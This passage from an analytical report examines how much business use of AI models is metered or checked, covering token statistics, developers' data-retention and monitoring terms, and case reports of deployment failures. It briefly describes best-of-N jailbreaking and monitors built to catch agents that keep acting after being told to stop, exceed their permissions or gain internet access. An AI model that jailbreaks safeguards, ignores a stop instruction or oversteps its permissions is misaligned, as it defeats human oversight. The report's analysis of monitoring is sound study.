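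Differences in price can push the error the other way. Vantage's *OpenRouter Provider Economics* (2026) estimates usage and spending on OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives software access to hundreds of models through one API. In late November 2026, the low-priced model GPT-6 Luna accounted for 49.0% of OpenAI's tokens there but only 1.9% of its revenue. By these figures, a dollar spent on Luna bought about fifty times as many tokens as a dollar spent on OpenAI's other models. Vantage infers revenue from observed traffic and prices, so the ratio may well be off, but the gap is too wide for a modest error to explain.

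About 96% of Luna's tokens on OpenRouter are input, so the model reads about 24 tokens for every one it writes. This ratio could come from programs that read long documents and return a short label or a few fields, or from long conversations in which the model rereads everything before each reply. The figure therefore can't show how much of the traffic is automated. If cheap models do most of the bulk processing, revenue figures will understate this kind of use, which is also the least watched.

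Differences in accounting also make it harder to compare companies by revenue. According to the research firm Sacra, Anthropic records the full amount that customers pay through cloud partners as revenue and counts the partner's share as an expense, while OpenAI records only the part it keeps from certain sales of this kind. If a customer paid a cloud platform $100 and the platform kept $20, Anthropic would report $100 of revenue and OpenAI would report $80 for the same number of outputs at the same price.

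### Data from a marketplace

Each developer's figures cover only its own models. To study the wider API market, Demirer and colleagues collected data on OpenRouter from its website and from older copies of its pages in the Internet Archive. For each model, the pages list prices, speed, the number of input and output tokens, and the number of requests. Some also show which applications used the model and for what kind of task. The researchers checked many of their findings against Azure data on firms' API use. Two of the four work at Microsoft, which explains their access to the Azure data, and a third works partly at Amazon, which also sells API access to models.

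OpenRouter handled over 100 trillion tokens in 2025. Open-weight models' share stayed below 30%, although they cost about 90% less than closed models of similar ability. Programmers mostly chose models close to the best available, while people who wanted translation or role-play used much weaker ones. On both OpenRouter and Azure, at least 90% of use went to models well below the most capable. The newest flagship model's performance may therefore be a poor guide to hidden use, since an insurer may be processing claims with a much weaker model.

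The study also found that more than half of firms used only one model in any given month. Among firms that used several, most sent over 90% of their traffic to one of them. This suggests that few firms use a second model regularly enough to notice where its answers differ.

OpenRouter has serious limits as a sample of business use. The 100 trillion tokens it handled in 2025 equal about ten days of Google's API traffic at the October 2025 rate, and Google's 35 largest cloud customers processed at least three times as many in a year. OpenRouter appeals to developers who want to switch between models, whereas a bank may sign a long contract with one cloud platform. Creative role-play makes up an unusually large part of OpenRouter's traffic, which is unlikely to be true of a hospital's. Demirer and colleagues also left out staff accounts and chat products, because they were studying the market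 for API access.

Neither dataset records whether anyone read an output, which is the most important gap for the present question. Role-play over an API usually has an attentive reader, the user who wrote the other half of the story, while a request from a claims pipeline may have no reader. Both kinds of request appear in the data as tokens, a model name and a date.

### Tokens, requests, decisions and people

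Companies count tokens because they charge by the token. As Demirer and colleagues explain, providers count four kinds: the prompt, the text that the model writes, hidden reasoning, and cached text, which the model has already processed and can reuse with less computation. Only the text that the model writes is output in the ordinary sense. A total that combines all four is a better measure of computation than of how many answers the models gave, and it is an even weaker measure of how many people those answers affected.

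Made-up numbers for the hypothetical insurer show how much the choice of unit matters. Suppose it uses a model for two purposes. An assistant on its public website has 20,000 conversations a month, each with a different customer and with five replies. Each reply takes 2,000 tokens in total, of which the model writes 300. The claims pipeline handles 10,000 claims a month and makes ten requests per claim, one for each of nine documents and one for the claim as a whole. Each request takes 8,000 tokens in total, of which the model writes 100.

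| Unit, per month | Public website assistant | Claims pipeline | Pipeline's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tokens | 200 million | 800 million | 80% |
| Tokens the model writes | 30 million | 10 million | 25% |
| Requests | 100,000 | 100,000 | 50% |
| People affected | 20,000 | 10,000 | 33% |
| Claims scored | 0 | 10,000 | 100% |

The insurer could truthfully report either that a quarter of its model's writing happens out of public view or that all of its automated claim scoring does.

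Coding agents, which work on software for long stretches with little supervision, can distort the count further. According to Axios' *Sam Altman dishes on OpenAI's top token user* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the heaviest user at the company goes through about 100 billion tokens a month and that somebody elsewhere uses even more. At that pace, one of the insurer's programmers would use a hundred times as many tokens as the website and the pipeline together. The pipeline's share of the insurer's tokens would fall from 80% to under 1%, even though it still scored the same 10,000 claimants' cases in the same way.

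A consequential output can be a single word. In September 2026, OpenAI introduced a Decisions API. According to *OpenAI年度发布会实录*, by the Chinese technology blog 赛博禅心 (2026), the API has Luna pick from a list of preset options in a fraction of a second. A company could use such a service to choose which claims to investigate. A million of those choices might take fewer output tokens than a few thousand long chat replies, and would barely change a total measured in quadrillions of tokens.

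Requests are the closest of these units to the "outputs per day" in the formula for expected reports, since each request normally produces one output that can be right or wrong. OpenRouter publishes request counts for its own traffic. Counts of decisions and people affected would be more useful for estimating harm, but the developers' figures don't include them. Google counts the users of its public products, and in May 2026 it also counted 8.5 million developers building with its models each month. It has no comparable count of the people affected by what those developers build.

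### Models that nobody meters

Some use doesn't enter any of these counts. The open-weight share on OpenRouter, which stayed below 30%, covers only models run on hosting companies' servers. Those companies bill for use, so they know how many tokens they processed even though the models' developers don't. An insurer that downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own computers can measure its traffic but has no reason to publish the result. The maker of a phone or medical device with a built-in model has no reason to publish either, and may not collect any data on use.

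Download counts are the closest thing to a measurement of how much models are used on local devices. Google's Gemma models are open-weight and small enough to run on such devices, and Pichai reported over 500 million downloads of them in April 2026 and over 900 million in July. But downloads are a poor measure of use, because someone may try a model once and delete it, a manufacturer may download one copy and install it in a million devices, and automated systems may fetch the same files repeatedly.

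The number of downloads leaves total use very uncertain, as two invented sets of assumptions show. If 1% of the 900 million downloads led to a copy in daily use, and each copy processed 10,000 tokens a day, the total would be 90 billion tokens a day, or 0.3% of Google's API traffic in July 2026. If 10% led to daily use, at a million tokens each, the total would be 90 trillion a day, nearly three times Google's API traffic. Neither assumption is absurd, since use can range from a phone drafting a few messages to a server sorting documents all night.

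OpenRouter's figure for open-weight models can't fill this gap. It could be too low for the market as a whole because it leaves out models run on users' own machines, or too high because firms that buy through the large cloud platforms may favour closed models more than OpenRouter's customers do.

### Lower and upper bounds

The bounds below are in tokens because Google gives both an API rate and a total only in that unit. They would probably be quite different if measured in requests or people affected.

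| Quantity | Lower bound | Upper bound | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| API share of Google's tokens, October 2025 | 19% | 24% | Lower: Google's total leaves out API traffic. Upper: the total includes it. |
| API share of Google's tokens, May 2026 | 21% | 26% | The same. |
| API traffic and Google's own developer tools, May 2026 | 22% | 29% | Lower: the total leaves out both. Upper: the total includes both, and they don't overlap. |
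| API share of Google's tokens, third quarter of 2026 | None | 44% | Upper: the total includes API traffic and hasn't fallen since May. There is no lower bound because the total may have grown by any amount. |
| Share of Google's tokens that no member of the public sees, May 2026 | 2% | None | Lower: everything except the work of Google's own developer tools reaches the public. There is no upper bound because Google doesn't separate its business products from Search and the Gemini app. |
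| Open-weight share of tokens on OpenRouter, 2025 | None | 30% | Hosted copies only. |
| Gemma models on users' own machines, as a multiple of Google's API traffic | Close to 0 | None | Lower: people rarely use the copies they download. There is no upper bound because one download can supply any number of devices. |

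## What developers can see of business traffic

Google and OpenAI can count the tokens passing through their APIs without anyone reading the text. How much of that text a developer could read depends on its data terms, any exemption the customer has obtained, and whether the customer buys the model directly or through a cloud platform. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI took opposite public positions on these terms, and each explained what it looks for in business traffic.

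### The default terms and the exemptions

By default, OpenAI keeps abuse monitoring logs of API use for up to 30 days. The logs can contain prompts, responses and information derived from them, such as the output of a classifier (here, a program that sorts text to spot forbidden uses). OpenAI may keep the logs longer if the law requires it or if it needs them to protect its services or other people. Since March 2023, it has not trained its models on API data unless the customer opts in.

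Many business processes take much longer than thirty days. If the hypothetical insurer's model misreads the note about the healed back on March 1, the log of that request will normally be deleted by March 31. If the claimant disputes the offer in May, only the insurer or its software supplier could still have both the doctor's note and the model's answer.

OpenAI offers some customers two ways to keep their prompts and responses out of the logs, modified abuse monitoring and zero data retention. Zero data retention also stops the main text services from saving responses, even when the customer's program requests storage. Customers need OpenAI's prior approval for either option and must accept additional requirements. The documentation refers applicants to the sales team and doesn't list the criteria. Approved customers become responsible for making sure their users follow OpenAI's policies.

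Where a customer wants its data stored can also affect whether OpenAI logs its prompts. Customers can choose a region, but for any region outside the United States they need approval for one of OpenAI's special retention controls. OpenAI therefore often doesn't log prompts from customers that want European storage, such as an insurer in Vienna.

The exemptions have gaps. ZDR doesn't fully cover the batch service, which processes large numbers of requests as one job. If the insurer sends a night's claims as a batch, the text of the claims stays out of the abuse monitoring logs, but OpenAI may still store the job's data until the insurer deletes it. OpenAI also scans images and files for child sexual abuse material and, whatever exemption the customer has, keeps flagged images for manual review.

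OpenAI separates customer content from what it calls system data, which includes usage statistics, support requests and the schema for structured output. So OpenAI could know that an insurer's schema has a yes-or-no field for pre-existing conditions but have no record of the doctor's note or the model's answer.

Developers keep more of what people write in public chat products than of what businesses send. Anthropic retained conversations on its consumer plans before 2026, and zero data retention never applied to OpenAI's consumer tiers, as The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* points out. Developers are therefore best placed to look for failures in the products where many users can also notice them.

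### Buying through Amazon, Google or Microsoft

A customer that buys a model through a cloud platform, such as Microsoft's Foundry or Amazon's Bedrock, usually puts another company between its data and the developer. Who holds the data can depend on which of the platform's products the customer chooses. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, Anthropic holds any data retained through Claude Platform on AWS, under the same controls as for its own API, while data retained through Bedrock stays with Amazon. Data retained on Google's Agent Platform stays in Google's cloud.

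This division makes it harder to connect events at different customers. Suppose an update causes a model to misread healed injuries, and one affected insurer buys from Anthropic, another uses Bedrock and a third uses Google. Even if all three insurers allowed retention, the evidence would be split among three companies. Attackers could also spread their activity across platforms. Anthropic relies on automated systems to assess retained data on every platform, but its public description of them doesn't explain how it would link activity on different clouds.

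### Anthropic's 30-day rule

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. Fable is generally available, while only approved partners can use Mythos. Anthropic designated both as Covered Models, its term for models whose abilities make misuse riskier. It required 30-day retention of their prompts and outputs on its own services and on every cloud platform.

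Nothing changed for most customers, because Anthropic or their cloud platform was already retaining their data. The rule affected organisations that had ZDR. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* noted that it overrode their existing agreements, including those for third-party platforms. They could keep ZDR for older Claude models but had to turn retention on to use the new ones. On Microsoft's Foundry, they had to create a separate subscription to do this.

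Anthropic mainly argued that some attacks are visible only across many requests. It gave the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping that one will get through. If each version independently had a 1% chance of success, an attacker who sent 300 would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. A system that examines each request and then discards it can't detect that the 300 belong together. Anthropic made the same argument about state-sponsored espionage and data extortion campaigns, whose individual steps can look harmless.

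By default, no one on Anthropic's staff can read the retained conversations. If an automated system flags one, a small group of approved reviewers can open it, and a log they can't alter records each time they do. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires keeping it.

Many business customers, especially in regulated industries, still found it difficult to use models that came with data retention. One reason, according to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, is that a company that lets a new supplier store sensitive data may have to notify all of its own customers and change its contracts with them. Many companies also work under rules about who may see certain documents, such as privileged legal material or drug-safety reports. Those rules might bar even a trustworthy, approved reviewer at Anthropic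 from reading them.

### OpenAI's alternative and Anthropic's revision

OpenAI responded to the same customers on August 19 with a preview of Private Safety Processing (PSP). Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted it directly with Anthropic's 30-day policy. OpenAI accepted Anthropic's point about detection, explaining in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that its existing checks for ZDR customers look at each interaction separately, and that some serious risks appear only when several are viewed together.

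In PSP, the content stays in storage the customer controls, or OpenAI stores it encrypted with keys the customer holds. Automated systems examine related interactions together. If they identify a risk, the customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI receives only its category and severity, which it can use to decide whether to act against the account. OpenAI staff don't see the content unless the customer shares it, for instance to appeal a decision.

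Anthropic changed course on September 1, when it released Fable 5.1 and announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS). Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported Anthropic's claim that EFS offers protection equivalent to zero data retention (ZDR) while letting the company police malicious use. Anthropic had developed EFS with more than 100 customers, including large American banks.

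Customers of Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) can turn on any of three options: storing the monitoring data in their own cloud account, encrypting it with their own keys, and fully automated review, in which no Anthropic employee needs to look at flagged content. Automated systems analyse a rolling window of traffic and send any flags to the customer's own staff. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that Anthropic doesn't charge for the system, though customers who store the data themselves pay their cloud provider for storage.

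| Arrangement | Where the content sits | Who holds the keys | What reaches the developer | Who reviews a flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 30-day retention, bought directly | With Anthropic | Anthropic, unless an eligible customer adds its own | Prompts and outputs | A small group of approved Anthropic staff |
| EFS with all three options on | In the customer's cloud account | The customer | Anthropic runs the detection but describes no signal to its own staff | The customer's staff |
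| ZDR with PSP | In storage the customer controls | The customer | The category and severity of the alert | The customer, while OpenAI decides whether to act against the account |
| PSP with storage at OpenAI | With OpenAI, encrypted | The customer, according to the August announcement | The category and severity of the alert | The same as for ZDR with PSP |

So by September the two companies agreed that detection requires a record of past requests and that customers can hold it. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, had said the August dispute was about how much original content a developer needs in addition to the signals. CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) reports his view that Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case itself, whereas OpenAI wanted to hold only the alert and leave the case with the customer. With EFS, Anthropic moved much closer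 to OpenAI's position.

Leaving the review to customers works well when the culprit is an outsider with stolen credentials or an employee breaking the rules, because the customer wants to catch both. It works less well when the customer itself is responsible, because the people who receive the flag may have good reason to ignore it. OpenAI's signal gives OpenAI some protection against this. Anthropic may have other protections, but its announcement focuses on threats that customers would want to stop.

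Customers have to trust that the automated systems send out only what the developer has promised. Gogia considered this a harder problem than building the system. OpenAI is working on technical guarantees, including confidential computing, which protects data from a machine's operator while the machine processes it, and remote attestation, which lets an outsider check which software the machine is running. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, an engineer who leads this work at OpenAI, lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the challenges. Updates are a problem because a customer may check one version of the software and then end up relying on the next.

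### The position at the start of December

CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* attributes the September change to pressure from business customers, but its headline overstates the change. In late November, Anthropic's *Covered Models* still listed 30-day retention as the default for every Fable and Mythos model, including the 5.2 versions released on November 9. It also still described a phased introduction of EFS starting in the autumn. Some customers may already have had EFS, but Anthropic hadn't announced that it was broadly available.

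Until EFS is ready, eligible customers can use the Fable models with ZDR, but only for their internal business applications. The offer excludes Mythos. Anthropic or a cloud provider contacts the organisations that qualify, and others can apply. The hypothetical insurer might get ZDR for its internal claims pipeline, but probably not for the assistant on its public website. An integrator that builds Claude into its software can offer this option to its business customers only under terms agreed with Anthropic.

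OpenAI planned to begin rolling out PSP in September and to publish a technical white paper the same month. By late November, its API documentation listed ZDR with PSP among the available controls. Customers had to set up their own storage and meet further technical requirements. The documentation also refers to an appendix of the white paper, so the paper evidently exists, but this reference doesn't establish when OpenAI completed it or how widely it has circulated. The documentation doesn't show how many customers use PSP.

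The same documentation makes the gap between the two companies look smaller than it did in August. OpenAI can withdraw ZDR or modified abuse monitoring from specific customers for particular models if it gives written notice in advance. Under one arrangement, formerly called Eyes Off, it then keeps the content on its own infrastructure in encrypted logs that its staff review only if the law requires it. Under another, Safety Retention, OpenAI may keep content that its classifiers have flagged, and its staff may read it. OpenAI can use Safety Retention only if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. Anthropic applied its rule to everyone who used certain models, whereas OpenAI can impose similar terms on individual customers.

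The dispute also concerned only the most capable models, which probably handle a small minority of business traffic, judging by the OpenRouter and Azure data. Anthropic's retention rule doesn't apply to its other models, so an insurer that runs its claims pipeline on one of them keeps its existing terms.

### Misuse and ordinary errors

These systems could expose some model failures as well as misuse by people. Anthropic lists offensive cyber and biological work and stolen credentials among the things EFS looks for, and cites autonomous misbehaviour by models as one reason for the monitoring. OpenAI's example for PSP is an agent that continues to act after someone has told it to stop. If the insurer's agent is allowed only to draft letters but starts sending them, such a monitor might flag it.

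Such a monitor has nothing to flag when the agent stays within its permissions but puts the wrong amount in a letter, or when a model reads an invoice total of $1,840 as $1,480. The invoice request and the answer are both ordinary bookkeeping, which doesn't fit a category such as "cyber misuse" or a severity rating based on how dangerous the activity is.

Biased summaries are well suited to analysis across many requests. One unsympathetic summary of a claim may be fair, but if summaries of similar injuries were consistently harsher for older claimants, someone would have to compare thousands of them to see the pattern. EFS and PSP both group related requests, which is also the first step in checking for bias, but neither company lists bias among the things its system looks for.

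OpenAI's and Anthropic's data terms and 2026 announcements don't describe any routine check of whether business customers' outputs are correct. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that OpenAI said on November 18 that it monitors its models across most internal and external uses. But the report's examples concern security and control, such as a research model gaining access to the internet, so they don't show that OpenAI also looks for wrong answers.

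Commentary on the dispute has also focused on confidentiality. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* suggests that anyone who sends private data to an AI service should ask where the company stores it, how long the company keeps it, and what the company does with it, such as training on it or showing it to people. A customer could get reassuring answers to all these questions and still not know whether anyone will notice when the model makes a mistake.

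Developers learn of some ordinary errors in other ways. Customers can opt in to sharing their data or contact support, and Anthropic investigated after faults degraded some of Claude's answers in 2025. OpenAI replays real conversations before a release, but it leaves out business traffic.

A developer that keeps the full text could look for many more errors than these. The log of the request about the healed back would contain both the doctor's note and the model's false "yes", so a second model could compare them without any other information about the claimant. It couldn't check whether the doctor was right, and it might make the same mistake as the first model, but it could still catch an error that nobody at the insurer had read.

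Checking every request in this way would be expensive, since the second model would have to reread the same documents. Checking a sample would cost much less. When a customer uses the Decisions API under private retention, for example, OpenAI may already keep a sample of requests, as well as flagged content, for automated safety review. If a developer checked 30,000 randomly chosen outputs from one customer and found no errors, it could be about 95% confident, by the rule of three, that the customer's error rate was below 1 in 10,000, provided the checker recognised every error.

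Such a check would need the customer's agreement as well as computing power. OpenAI keeps abuse monitoring logs to enforce its policies and prevent harmful use, but a bank that lets a supplier search its traffic for stolen credentials may still object to the supplier grading its loan summaries. The developer also may not know what the customer considers correct. One insurer may want every old injury recorded as a pre-existing condition, while another wants only those that still cause symptoms.

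EFS and the customer-storage version of PSP might make checking easier for customers. A customer that stores the monitoring data itself has requests and answers in one place, so its staff could sample them and compare each summary with its source. Gogia cautions that PSP is not designed as a forensic record for businesses, so a customer may still need its own logs to reconstruct a decision. In his view, zero retention moves the work of investigation to the customer without reducing it.

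### Learning from traffic in aggregate

A developer can also study large amounts of traffic without having staff read individual conversations. Anthropic introduced Clio, its system for doing this, in December 2024. A model extracts a few attributes from each conversation, such as what the user wanted done. The system groups conversations with similar attributes, and a model writes a title and a short description for each group, leaving out private details. Analysts see descriptions only of groups large enough to protect the people in them. They can move between broad themes, such as software development, and the narrower tasks within them.

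Anthropic's first study with Clio covered about a million conversations from the free and Pro versions of its chat product, so it left out business traffic. In September 2025, the company extended this kind of analysis to a sample of API traffic for its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people and firms use Claude. It classified 77% of that API use as automation, in which the customer hands over a task with little back-and-forth, compared with about half of chat use. The sample came from Anthropic's own API, so it didn't cover Claude use on Bedrock or Google's cloud. Later studies also can't include requests that leave no stored text under ZDR.

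The 77% figure measures how customers use the model, not whether its answers were right. In a chat, a dissatisfied user may write "that's wrong" or ask again, and a system like Clio could group such replies together. The insurer's automated pipeline sends the doctor's note, receives a "yes" and moves on to the next claim. If the answer breaks the schema, the pipeline may send the request again, and the developer could notice an unusual number of repeats. A false "yes" in the right format causes no repeat, so it looks the same as a correct one in the developer's records.

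## Case reports of failures in business deployments and how they were found

Users, customers and outsiders find some failures in business products, and a few companies have explained in detail how this happened. Anthropic's September 2025 account is the most useful. The same faults affected its chat product, coding agent and API, and Anthropic gave separate figures for customers who bought Claude through Amazon and Google.

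### Three bugs at Anthropic in 2025

In early August 2025, some users began to complain that Claude's answers had got worse. At first, Anthropic couldn't tell these complaints apart from the usual variation in feedback. It began to investigate in late August, when the complaints became more frequent and persistent. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) attributes the decline to three separate bugs in the infrastructure that runs the models.

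The first bug sent requests to the wrong servers. Anthropic had configured some servers for an upcoming version of its Sonnet 4 model that could take in a million tokens at once. From August 5, about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests went to these servers by mistake and got worse answers. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed requests misrouted many more, and in the worst hour, on August 31, the bug affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Once a request had gone to the wrong server, the follow-up messages usually went there too, so some users had a much higher share of their requests misrouted than these percentages. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during this period had at least one message misrouted.

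The second bug began on August 25 with a faulty configuration of servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. A language model writes by giving each possible next token a probability and picking from the likely ones. These servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers and syntax errors appeared in code. The bug affected two Opus models until August 28 and Sonnet 4 until September 2.

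The third bug affected how the models chose each token. Anthropic's models calculate probabilities at 16-bit precision, but the compiler, which translates the code into instructions for the chip, converted some operations to 32-bit. The operations could then give different results for which token was the most probable, and that token was sometimes dropped from consideration. Anthropic had worked around one form of this problem in December 2024. In late August 2025 it removed the workaround because it had deployed new code that it believed fixed the cause. But the workaround had also been hiding a deeper fault in a fast, approximate method of finding the most probable tokens. This method returned completely wrong results for certain combinations of batch size and model configuration.

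Anthropic confirmed that the third bug affected its Haiku 3.5 model and thought it had probably affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. The same prompt could work in one request and fail in the next, and the bug could appear or disappear when an engineer turned on a debugging tool.

Customers had very different exposure to the three bugs depending on where they bought the model.

| Where the customer bought Claude | Share of Sonnet 4 requests misrouted | Second and third bugs |
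|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own service | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour | Affected |
| Amazon Bedrock | 0.18% at its peak | Not affected |
| Google Cloud's Vertex AI | Under 0.0004% between August 27 and September 16 | Not affected |

The hypothetical insurer's claims pipeline makes 100,000 requests a month. Anthropic's own API, at a steady rate of 0.8%, would have misrouted 800 of them, Bedrock at most 180, and Google's platform probably none. A misrouted request could still get a correct answer. If a tenth of the 800 answers were wrong, the insurer would have 80 errors spread over many kinds of field, too few to stand out in its monthly counts.

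### Why Anthropic's tests missed them

Before a change goes live, Anthropic normally runs benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance measurements. Its engineers also spot-check the change and try it on a small group of users. None of these checks captured what users were reporting. One reason Anthropic gives is that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. A coding agent that writes a bad line may see the error message and correct it, so it still passes the test. The same test could miss errors that matter in a pipeline that asks for one "yes" or "no", because the model has no second step in which to recover.

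The routing bug also existed only in the live system, where Anthropic didn't run its quality evaluations continuously. It has since promised to do so, and to use evaluations that better distinguish a working system from a broken one. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* quotes software engineer Mike Hearn criticising the apparent lack of unit tests (small automatic tests of single pieces of code). Hearn was judging by code that Anthropic had written to demonstrate the bug to the compiler's engineers, so his criticism may not apply to Anthropic's whole test suite.

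Privacy controls slowed the diagnosis because they limit when Anthropic's engineers can read conversations, especially ones that users haven't submitted as feedback. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, highlighted Anthropic's admission that this kept engineers from examining the bad answers they needed to reproduce the bugs. If a customer has zero data retention, there may be no stored answer to examine.

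These controls don't explain why Anthropic failed to detect the bugs itself. It could have found the first bug by counting ordinary requests on the long-context servers, without reading any of them. Test prompts could have revealed the stray Thai characters, and Anthropic has since added a check for them. It could have looked for the third bug by comparing the approximate method with an exact one. All three bugs were in systems that Anthropic controlled, which makes them easier for a developer to find than a misread medical note in a customer's file.

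Anthropic could tell from public complaints that something was wrong, but the complaints seemed to contradict one another because each bug caused different symptoms at different rates on different platforms. When negative reports jumped on August 29, Anthropic didn't immediately connect them with that day's routing change. The complaints became more useful once engineers knew what to look for. For example, user reports about Opus 3 matched the third bug, and Anthropic reversed the change behind it for that model on September 12. In its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic thanked users for "detailed community reports" that had helped it identify and isolate the bugs.

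The log lists the API among the affected products, but Anthropic doesn't say whether any of the useful reports came from companies running automated pipelines. Those companies benefited either way, because they shared servers with many chat and coding users who complained. Complaints from users of a public product can therefore protect customers whose own outputs nobody reads. They offer much less protection against a fault that occurs only on a business platform. If the misrouting had affected only Bedrock, at 0.18% of requests or less, there might never have been enough complaints to start an investigation. Bedrock was also the last of the three platforms to get the complete fix, on September 18, six weeks after the bug began.

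### Claude Code in spring 2026

For about six weeks in March and April 2026, Claude Code users complained that it had become less capable. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on April 23, traces the complaints to three changes in the software around the model. The API was unaffected, but the changes reached the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit other companies use to build agents, so some embedded products may also have got worse.

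The first change came on March 4, when Anthropic lowered the default setting for how long the model reasons, because long reasoning sometimes made the program appear frozen. In Anthropic's tests, the lower setting had made results only slightly worse. Users preferred the better answers, and Anthropic restored the old setting on April 7.

The second was a bug in a March 26 update. The update was supposed to clear the model's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, but it cleared the reasoning again at every later turn. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users found it forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10.

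The third change, on April 16, added an instruction to the system prompt to keep text between actions to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Weeks of internal testing had shown no decline in performance. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each, using a broader set of tests. One of these tests showed a 3% drop in performance, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on April 20.

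The March 26 bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce, and one of them hid it in most sessions. Finding the cause took more than a week. Anthropic later had two of its models review the faulty code, and Opus 4.7 found the bug while the older Opus 4.6 didn't. Stronger automatic review might catch similar bugs before release, although in this test Anthropic already knew which changes to submit.

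Anthropic credited the eventual discovery to users who had used the program's feedback command or posted examples that Anthropic's engineers could reproduce. Willison (2026) concluded that the many complaints were based on real problems.

The most thorough outside evidence came from Stella Laurenzo, who analysed 6,852 session files and 234,000 tool calls, according to the personal blog ice-ice-bear (2026). Rentier Digital's blog post *Claude Code Was Broken for 6 Weeks* dates the audit to April 2 and describes Laurenzo as an AI director at the chipmaker AMD. Anthropic had been investigating since early March and had reversed the first two changes by April 10, and the third change came after the audit, so the post overstates the case when it argues that AMD caught the problem before Anthropic did. Still, the audit is a good example of how a professional user with complete logs can contribute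 more than someone who can only report that the answers seem worse.

Any company that builds a product on a model has to write a system prompt and decide how much of a conversation to keep, so it can make the same mistakes. Claude Code had enough users to produce six weeks of complaints, but an integrator that sells claims software to a few dozen insurers would have far fewer people to report problems.

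### A fault that appeared on the bill

LiteLLM makes software that passes a company's requests on to models from different providers. In July 2026, two versions of the software broke prompt caching, which makes repeated requests cheaper, for Claude Code sessions that ran through Amazon Bedrock. In their incident report, Wang, Dholakia and Jaffer (2026) explain that every request still succeeded and returned a correct answer. But among the customers who reported the problem, the share of text served from the cache fell from about 90% to between 25% and 45%, and daily spending for the same usage doubled or tripled.

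The fault lasted six days, from July 4 to July 10. Anthropic could not easily notice it, because the traffic went through an integrator's software and then Amazon's platform. LiteLLM could have caught it with a test that measured cache use as well as the answers. The customers found it through their bills, which they could check without reading the outputs. If the fault had made one answer in a hundred wrong and left the cost unchanged, neither the bill nor the cache rate would have revealed it.

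### Confidential emails in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat is an assistant in Microsoft's office software that can answer questions from a worker's emails and files. An employer can label emails as confidential and set a data loss prevention (DLP) policy that stops Copilot from processing them. In early 2026, Copilot summarised confidential emails in the Sent Items and Drafts folders despite such policies.

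Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) reports that customers first raised the problem on January 21. Microsoft issued a service notice on February 3. The Stack, which saw a log of Microsoft's notices, found that Microsoft had identified the cause and started to deploy a fix within three hours of logging the fault. According to The Stack, it is unclear whether January 21 is the date of the first reports or of the update that broke the policy. If customers first reported the problem that day, almost two weeks passed before Microsoft acknowledged the fault. On February 19, Microsoft was still monitoring the fix as it reached the remaining customers.

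Few people paid attention to the notice until the news site BleepingComputer reported on it two weeks later. The Stack suggests that the mild wording was partly to blame, since the first notice mentioned only that Copilot was "improperly summarizing email messages". However, the version that the UK's National Health Service reposted on its support portal, quoted in Briefly's *Copilot Chat bug bypasses DLP on 'Confidential' email*, included the explicit statement that Copilot was processing labelled messages despite a DLP policy. The entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, *Microsoft Copilot AI Bug Exposes Confidential Emails by Bypassing Security Controls* (2026), is dated February 18.

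This failure was hard to recognise because the summaries could be accurate. A worker who asked about a project and got a summary of an email they had sent would probably be satisfied, unless they remembered that the policy should have blocked it. Even a specialist writing for Office365ITPros learned of the fault from a reader's comment, although their own organisation was affected.

A simple test can reveal this failure. The same specialist sent a labelled email about an invented "Project Bunny" and asked Copilot about it. The fix had arrived by then, and Copilot answered that it had found a reference but couldn't disclose the contents. Microsoft could have run this test before release without access to any customer's mail, and a customer could run it daily.

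The harm appears to have been limited. Microsoft said that the user had written the emails and that nobody gained access to information they weren't already authorised to see. It didn't answer The Stack's question about whether sensitive information had crossed boundaries within organisations.

### Invented references in a paid report

The Australian government paid the consultancy Deloitte 440,000 Australian dollars, about $290,000, for a report on the computer system that automates penalties for welfare recipients. The employment department published the 237-page report in July 2025. The report contained references to academic papers that don't exist and a made-up quotation from a federal court judgment (Fortune, 2025).

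Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, recognised the errors and alerted the media. According to *Deloitte AI report* (2025), which reproduces an Australian Financial Review article, Deloitte began investigating less than a month after publication. In early October, the department posted a corrected version that omitted more than a dozen of the original references and footnotes. In it, Deloitte disclosed that it had used Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's cloud version of OpenAI's models. Deloitte maintained that the corrections didn't affect the findings or recommendations, and agreed to a partial refund.

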